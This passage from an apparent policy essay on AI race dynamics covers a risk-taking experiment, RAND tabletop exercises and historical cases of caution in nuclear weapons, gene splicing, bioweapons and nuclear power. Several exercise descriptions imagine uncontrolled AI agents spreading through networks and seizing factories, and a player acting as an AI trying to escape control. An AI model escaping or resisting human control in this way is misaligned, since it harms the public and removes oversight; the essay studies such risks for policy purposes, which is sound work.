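Under these rules, a high risk could make it better to lose on purpose. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe. A player who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, so they never win and never risk a setback. Over nine rounds they would earn about 17 points, compared with an expected 7 from always playing Unsafe and tying. But coming second would not protect anyone in a race that might end in a catastrophe for everybody.

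The experiment also can't show how much competition matters, because Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the competition, and every player had a rival. They warn that their findings about rivals are associations. A rival's last move is partly a response to the player's own earlier moves, so the influence runs in both directions. Matching some players with a computer that followed a fixed script would help to separate these effects.

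The players were quite different from the people who run AI companies. Their average age was 28.5, and they were competing for a few pounds against a stranger they would never meet. An executive has to consider shareholders, staff, regulators and a reputation, and can call a competitor. These differences could make real labs either more or less cautious than the players. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to the structure of a race than about how often a lab would cut corners.

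### Officials in a simulated crisis

In tabletop exercises, players take on the roles of decision-makers, hear about an imagined crisis and discuss what to do, rather than playing for points. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of these exercises for officials, industry leaders and academics.

A typical exercise in its "Day After AGI" series lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and advise an imaginary American president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. Note-takers record what the players' decisions seemed to depend on.

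*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario opens with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers to be AGI and asks the government for direct support.

This game is close to a pure test of fear of rivals, and many of the players' suggestions would have sped up American AI. They often proposed investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and discussed giving labs access to classified data. But the players disagreed about the overall aim. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about the threat to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety recommended steps towards an understanding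 with China, even if these reduced the United States' advantage.

Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Several of the models in the previous sections make the same assumption, but the players recognized that they didn't know whether it was true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage would last. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had to act.

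A second *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

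The report lists 50 participant slots across the four runs. Current or former government officials filled 17 and analysts filled the rest. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials, including three who had held senior posts.

In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
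- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI had acted by itself, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

The players recognized that they couldn't do all of these at once. Preparing to confront China over Taiwan would make it very hard to work closely with China against a rogue AI. So they looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

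Players in Robot Insurgency were trying to contain an emergency, and none of these measures was a decision to develop AI more slowly. They wanted cooperation to stop AI agents that had already escaped. A government could work with a rival on that for a month and then resume the race. Still, the scenario suggests that a shared danger can make a rival look like a partner, at least when everyone is sure that the danger is real and that the rival didn't cause it.

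### Simulating the race itself

In some exercises, the AI improves as the game goes on. Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors say they drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, an imagined account of how advanced AI might arrive. Steven Adler, in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, describes playing the AI in one of the team's exercises. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and his AI became more capable with each round, including at training more powerful successors.

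Having a person play the AI makes the format closer to a race to automate AI research than RAND's two scenarios are, because their AI's behaviour is scripted. But Adler points out that his plans as the AI were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. If the person playing the AI can't think of a good way to escape control, the other players may conclude that going fast is safer than it is. A person with a vivid imagination could make them more likely to overestimate the danger.

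The roles and rules of a simulated crisis affect its outcome as much as the players do. If a role description tells the person playing the president to be terrified of AI, a decision to pause AI development follows partly from that description. If the rules make AI research accelerate every round, the players will experience an intelligence explosion whether or not one is possible in reality. These exercises can reveal consequences the designers missed, but they can't confirm the designers' assumptions.

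RAND's scenarios have the same limitation. Smith and colleagues explain that they deliberately emphasized the risk of losing control of AI because its potential size made it worth preparing for, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely that loss is.

These exercises also don't show how often governments would slow down. RAND designed the series to identify the information, capabilities and plans that a government would need in a crisis. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario between runs and left the search for trends across more runs to later work. The larger exercises have a similar purpose. For a third *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions of a scenario about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van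 Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises meant to help senior officials deal with emerging AI risks, in which 15 to 20 officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members.

### Danger, rivals and blame

The two methods seem to give conflicting results on how danger affects decisions. In the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect, although most formal models predict more caution as the danger grows. In RAND's exercises, players who took the danger seriously gave very different advice from those who didn't.

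Most of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of danger the players faced. In the experiment, players faced a private loss, which they could limit by taking fewer risks or avoid by coming second. RAND's players were considering harm to whole countries, which no country could escape by letting another win. A shared danger like this gives competitors a reason to cooperate, whereas a private one only gives each a reason to be careful with its own product.

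The two studies also differ in what the researchers controlled. Fernández Domingos and Han set the level of risk, so they could compare groups that faced different levels. In Two Moonshots, all the players heard the same story but brought different beliefs to it. A player who already wanted to outpace China might have played down the danger for that reason. The exercise shows that the two opinions go together, but it can't show that making officials more afraid of AI would change their advice.

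The results of the two methods agree more closely on how players respond to rivals. The experiment's players tended to match a rival's risky move, and the players in Two Moonshots who feared China's programme wanted to answer it with a faster American one. The experiment gives better evidence that players respond to what a rival has just done than that they respond to being behind. If the same holds for governments, news that a competitor has abandoned its precautions might speed up the race more than news that it has taken the lead.

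An experiment could test both fear of rivals and fear of the technology by changing one rule, so that a setback for either player wiped out the earnings of both. Some pairs could face a small shared risk and others a large one, and some players could race against the clock without a rival. If people still matched each other's Unsafe moves when the shared risk was high, that would be much stronger evidence that fear of rivals can outweigh fear of the technology.

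Players in Robot Insurgency didn't know at first which fear applied, a complication that such an experiment would miss. While they were unsure who was behind the attack, the possibility of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses. In the scenario, they found out after a week. If a real investigation took longer, a government might move against its rival before learning that it needed the rival's help.

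## Nuclear weapons from 1939 to 1963

The United States started building an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. It kept going after that fear had gone, and was soon racing the Soviet Union instead. The two countries agreed on their first limits only in 1963, 18 years after the first nuclear explosion. Many of the once-secret files are now public, so we can compare what people in this race said they feared with what they did.

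### A race against Germany

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Within months, an attempt to prevent a race through secrecy had failed, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its possible military uses. In early 1939 he asked Enrico Fermi and a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish results suggesting that one was possible, but the French team published anyway. On 29 April, a week after the team's second article, German officials met secretly to discuss fission and started a secret project.

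Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, told the National Security Archive that he had thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to push it out of his mind, but he kept worrying that German scientists might have fewer scruples. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had written. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), Einstein's letters drew attention to Carl von Weizsäcker, a nuclear physicist with close ties to the German government who would know that such a weapon was possible.

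Fear didn't speed up the American programme much at first. The programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in its last three. Ord traces the change to British research. The head of the programme had filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists, and it stayed filed until Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. Officials had known about the German threat since 1939, but they committed large sums only after scientists persuaded them that the bomb was feasible.

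In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield writes that the Nazis decided against their own Manhattan Project in 1942. British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany wouldn't get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but the Americans didn't accept the little that the British told them. Makhijani (1995) found in *“Always” the target?* that American planners had apparently rejected Germany as the first target by May 1943 and were considering the Japanese fleet, which the scientists working on the bomb didn't know.

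In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, American intelligence officers in Strasbourg found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Rotblat said this news made him decide to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

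Fear of Germany had also been the main motive for many of Rotblat's colleagues, but almost none of them left the project. They most often told him they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. The CERN Courier reports that by 1944 many scientists on the project had also begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war, yet few questioned whether to continue.

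The work did not slow at the end of 1944, as it should have if fear of Germany alone had set the pace. By then the project had a huge organization behind it, and the people in charge had found other uses for the bomb, mainly ending the war quickly. Some officials also expected it to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

Rotblat may not have left the project purely for reasons of conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a biographer's argument that the head of the British mission had diplomatic reasons to remove Rotblat, who had refused to become a British or American citizen. Rotblat warned in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he had left out personal matters of some importance. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, the historian Stan Norris adds that Groves tried to limit news about Germany to keep the scientists working. Some of those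 who stayed may therefore have feared a German bomb for months after Groves had stopped fearing one.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, a small group of physicists in Berkeley considered whether an atomic explosion could destroy the world. Edward Teller pointed out that the air is full of nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. If the reaction heated the air faster than the air could cool, it might spread across the planet.

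Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe did the calculation. Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the reaction turned out to be "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller had a colleague, Emil Konopinski, study the question in more detail.

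Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy nuclear reactions would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the more dangerous value. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that the losses always exceeded the gains. The report circulated at Los Alamos but stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

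The three physicists ended the paper less confidently. Wellerstein points out on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He isn't sure they had relied on exactly this argument before the test.

Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In Horgan's account, Compton said he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were slightly less than one in three million. (A commenter on Wellerstein's post, citing Daniel Ellsberg, gives the odds as three in a million, nine times as high.) Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of disaster at all. If Buck was right, Compton had set a level of risk to the world above which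 he would let the enemy win, which people in a race seldom do.

Checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere took some physicists away from other work, but there is no sign that it delayed the bomb. Because the result was reassuring, nobody had to choose between stopping and possibly losing to Germany. The precaution was also unusually easy to agree on, because a burning atmosphere would have killed both sides.

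The people who judged the risk were also building the bomb. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman objected in a letter that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Wellerstein could not establish whether the letter changed anything. In a letter of October 1945, Teller wrote that the first atomic test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had extrapolated further from known facts. He added that the hydrogen bomb's danger lay in human behaviour and not in physics. Wellerstein suspects Teller of exaggerating the first test's risk to make the hydrogen bomb sound safer.

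### The plan for international control

After Hiroshima, politicians and scientists openly discussed giving up national control of the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, with a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026). The committee thought ordinary inspections could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so the authority would take over the world's uranium and thorium, starting at the mines. Any country running its own mine or enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

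The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of it to the United Nations. On 14 June Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. His version added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and work out controls afterwards.

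Each country's plan required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviets open their mines and laboratories to foreigners and stop their bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and could back out. The Soviet plan would have had the Americans disarm with no way to check that the Soviets weren't secretly building a bomb. As in a Stag Hunt, both countries might have preferred a world without the bomb, but neither trusted the other enough to go first.

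The United States and the Soviet Union had good reason to distrust each other. Stalin was running a large bomb programme, and Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The United States exploded two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks on international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government could endorse international control to look peaceful while expecting the other side to refuse.

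Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United Nations finally created in 1957, was much weaker than the agency Baruch had proposed. Signore Galilei tentatively concludes that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Baruch's failure also shows how little fear of a technology can achieve alone. Many of the people involved sincerely feared nuclear war, but their fear didn't settle who should disarm first.

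### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days. Teller and others called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times more powerful.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer. On 30 October all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wrote that the United States should never build it, because it could be used to exterminate civilians. They did not think American restraint would stop the Soviets, but they doubted that building the bomb would deter them either. They argued that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States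 could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs.

In terms of the two-player models, the six were arguing that fear of rivals should be small, because a country that held back while its rival went ahead would lose little. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking all countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge might work without inspectors, since a country would have to test its bomb and others would probably detect the test.

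On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. According to the usual account, he asked his advisers at their final meeting whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. A few days earlier, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Wellerstein lists the Soviet test, the hydrogen bomb debate and Fuchs among the shocks that defeated efforts to make American nuclear policy less secretive. The first American hydrogen device exploded on 1 November 1952, with about 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

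Truman may have been right that the Soviets would not hold back. They had started work on a hydrogen bomb before his decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. Herbert York, the first director of America's second weapons laboratory, nevertheless argued in *The Advisors* that the United States could safely have waited, because even if the Soviets had tested first, it could have caught up before their lead mattered. Sakharov and York could both be right, since the United States might have lost very little by waiting even if the Soviets did not wait.

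*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, concludes that apparently any weapon that can be built will be. The events of 1949 support a weaker conclusion, because the best-informed scientists in the country thought they could stop and lost the argument to officials who believed the rival would continue.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

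Belfield writes that the Soviets decided against a build-up in 1958. By September 1961, American analysts had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later put the true number of missiles at four.

Some of the people who spread fear of a rival benefited from it. The Air Force wanted more missiles, its contractors wanted to sell them, and John F. Kennedy used claims of a missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Their fear may still have been sincere, but they had little reason to question it.

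Belfield argues that in both the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up, the United States raced against an opponent that wasn't racing, and that both efforts mainly sped up dangerous developments. He notes that Einstein and Ellsberg each came to see his own part as the greatest mistake of his life. Belfield's argument is stronger for the missiles than for the bomb. Germany did have a nuclear project in 1939, and nobody in Washington could have known that it would fail. The United States was also in a real race once the Soviet Union had started its own programme.

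After better information corrected the estimate, the United States continued its build-up and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Mistaken fear of a Soviet lead had helped to put the United States ahead.

### Cuba and the first agreements

The American lead was one reason Khrushchev secretly sent missiles in 1962 to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and historians disagree about which reason mattered more. After Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, the two leaders spent days trying to avoid a war, and some of their messages took hours to arrive. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

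In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Neither side had to give up any weapons. In August they joined Britain in signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union may have agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 because they had found a limit they could check, and not only because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter debris that other countries can collect, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It still allowed underground tests, because small ones were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to cover those, and the Soviets would accept no more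 than three.

Earlier offers help to separate the two explanations:

| Date | Western offer | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | Ban on tests in the atmosphere | Refused |
| September 1961 | Ban on tests in the atmosphere, without new inspections | Refused |
| August 1962 | Ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Refused |
| July 1963 | Ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Accepted |

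Atmospheric tests were not much easier to detect in July 1963 than in August 1962, so verification explains what the treaty covered better than it explains when the Soviets agreed. The Cuban missile crisis happened between the last two offers, so fear of nuclear war is a plausible reason the Soviets changed their position.

But the United States and the Soviet Union had also just finished large series of tests. The Soviet Union had quarrelled openly with China, and both the Soviets and the Americans wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. Fear of the weapon had been growing since 1954, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fear probably made the governments want an agreement, and what they could verify determined which agreement they got. We can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

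The restraint was also limited. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew for another two decades. Ferguson (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the superpowers did not agree to limit their arsenals until the 1970s. In his view, the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up.

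### How well the comparison fits AI

Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is close enough to guide policy. He likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. China is behind in AI and may fear an American cyberattack, so it might act first, perhaps by taking control of shipping around Taiwan, where nearly all of the most advanced chips are made. To prevent this, he proposes an arms control agreement between the two countries. He also wants American companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

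Ferguson expects China to need an agreement now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But by his own account of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to catch up before accepting limits. He replies, in effect, that Truman's government showed more self-restraint than today's American government, which would give China more to fear than Stalin had. That greater fear might just as easily make China race harder.

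Belfield's warning applies more directly. American officials overestimated a secretive rival's missiles for years, and a government could make the same mistake about the hidden progress of foreign AI labs. The labs' public claims might mislead it, as Khrushchev's boasts misled American officials.

Commercial incentives are an important difference between the nuclear arms race and the AI race. Ferguson notes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors, so nuclear technology has mostly been a weapon that governments paid for. AI has a huge civilian market that pays for much of the research. A company that pauses may lose sales to its competitors, a risk governments didn't face when they stopped building bombs. Even if Washington and Beijing made peace, the companies would still want to race for profit.

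Private ownership also makes an agreement harder to carry out. The governments that signed the 1963 test ban controlled their own bomb programmes, whereas a government that signed an AI treaty would have to make its companies comply. In 2022, Ord hoped that AI might avoid the same kind of arms race, because the world was not on the brink of total war and the technology was not a weapon. That hope looks weaker now that officials speak of AI as a contest with China and the Defense Department buys from the labs.

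AI progress is also much harder to see than a nuclear test. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and few uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often the same technology. Inspectors who could verify limits on AI would also learn economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. The cartel might reduce the risk of states misjudging a rival's weapons, but it wouldn't slow a commercial lab that was automating its own research.

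The world had also seen what an atomic bomb could do before it tried to control the technology. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such visceral harm before people try to control them. However, even seeing such harm doesn't guarantee an agreement. Baruch presented his plan only ten months after Hiroshima, and it still failed.

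Nuclear weapons can't be used to design better ones. The United States had a four-year monopoly, but its scientists needed more than seven years after their first atomic test to explode a hydrogen device. Governments had 17 years between the first test and the Cuban missile crisis to learn how dangerous their rivalry was. If AI agents greatly speed up AI research, a lead could grow faster and governments would have less time to learn. That would strengthen fear of rivals and leave fewer chances for an alarming event to lead to an agreement.

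In one respect, restraint could be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon has no aims of its own, and apart from accidents and fallout, people mostly feared that an enemy would use it. An AI system that escaped control would endanger the country or company that built it, which could be a reason to hold back even while a rival races ahead. But the builder would first have to believe in the danger. In 1942 Bethe used well-understood physics to check Teller's worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he quickly convinced his colleagues that it would not. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for loss of control.

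## Caution after alarms in other technologies

In 1974 biologists put off some gene-splicing experiments, even though they had no calculation like Bethe's to settle whether the work was safe. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 while starting a huge secret programme to make them. American nuclear regulators tightened their rules for years after a reactor accident that killed nobody, but aviation regulators let Boeing's 737 MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people. Caution held up better when somebody could enforce the rules and see who was breaking them. The amount of harm doesn't explain the differences between these cases.

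### Gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people and urged Berg to stop. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

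Time's *Doomsday* reports that by 1974 other scientists were asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria, to do the kind of experiment Berg had given up. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined animal virus genes to DNA that could copy itself. Nothing had gone wrong yet, and they wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

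Scientists universally observed this moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later, about 150 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work, issued rules based on their recommendations. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

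The NIH's director, Fredrickson, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he issued the rules before finishing an environmental review partly because the voluntary agreements scientists had made at Asilomar were "losing their hold". The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke its rules, a power Berg's group had lacked.

Some of the scientists also had money at stake. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the appeal. Laboratories were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin. Yi recounts that in early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His team discovered the breach but kept working with the clones for a while before destroying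 them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university reported that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the young scientists.

Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory of the highest security level, so Boyer's company, Genentech, built an artificial gene, which the strictest rules didn't cover. The rules changed Genentech's method, but nobody dropped out of the race because of them.

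The NIH then relaxed the limits in steps, most of which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out:

- In December 1978 it exempted many experiments and lowered the precautions for others.
- In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for some work with *E. coli* K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12.
- In April 1982 it kept the remaining rules compulsory for institutions it funded, after its advisers had turned down a proposal to make them voluntary.

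Caution faded here mainly because the danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. But many of the people weighing the evidence also wanted to do the experiments, a conflict of interest that Roy Curtiss, a scientist in the field, raised at a public hearing in 1976. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

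### Biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the country destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, just after 25 years of work had produced usable weapons.

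No single alarm explains Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, which the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary of Tucker and Mahan's study (2013) attributes to a "confluence" of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. One alarm came in 1968, when nerve gas from an army test site in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep, which turned many Americans against both chemical and biological weapons. Nixon also gave up little, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

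Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed inspectors to visit suspected sites. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

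The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the Soviet Union was massively expanding its programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Many of their scientists were trying to make germs deadlier by genetic engineering. David Baltimore had opened the Asilomar meeting on the dangers of genetic engineering by asking the biologists there not to discuss its military uses.

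Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to between 1969 and 1971. He considers the geopolitical threats Soviet leaders saw, how the military chose its weapons, and the poor state of Soviet biology. Biologists who wanted to catch up with the West could "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. Fear of rivals probably helped them. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had merely hidden their weapons work. The Soviet documents remain secret, so historians can't tell how much each motive contributed.

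In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the biological weapons programme continued. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty banning such weapons.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, nevertheless count the convention as a success. It has 188 member states, and they know of no documented biological attack by one state on another in its 50 years. The Soviet programme, which their article doesn't mention, weakens the case for a treaty without inspections. Governments may have become more reluctant to use these weapons, but the ban didn't stop the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, from making them.

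### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to a reactor's cooling system stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material, and most studies have found no measurable harm to the health of people nearby.

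The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. It then demanded better instruments, training and emergency plans. Before the end of 1979 the power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because they had learned that an accident at one company's plant could threaten all of them.

This caution lasted for decades. The commission did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012. The essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* treats the accident as proof that a single event can cripple an industry, even if no deaths are conclusively linked to it. According to the essay, activists used the accident to get rules so costly that new plants stopped making economic sense.

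The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island probably gets too much credit for stopping new reactor orders in the United States. Power companies had ordered few reactors since 1974 and had already cancelled dozens, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and reactors had become much more expensive to build and finance. After the accident, companies still finished many of the plants they had started, and the number of American reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The accident made existing plants safer and helped put companies off starting new ones, which they already had other reasons to avoid.

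American power companies also faced less competitive pressure than AI labs do. Most had a local monopoly, so a company that gave up on a reactor could burn coal without losing customers to a bolder rival. France, which had little coal or oil of its own, kept building and was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors by 1990. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor so that its owner would restart it. The reactor had closed five years earlier because it was losing money, but data centres were now pushing up demand for electricity, and the owner could again hope to profit.

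The Three Mile Island accident also followed an earlier warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water too soon. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but it still hadn't done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened, 18 months after the one at Davis-Besse.

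### Boeing's 737 MAX

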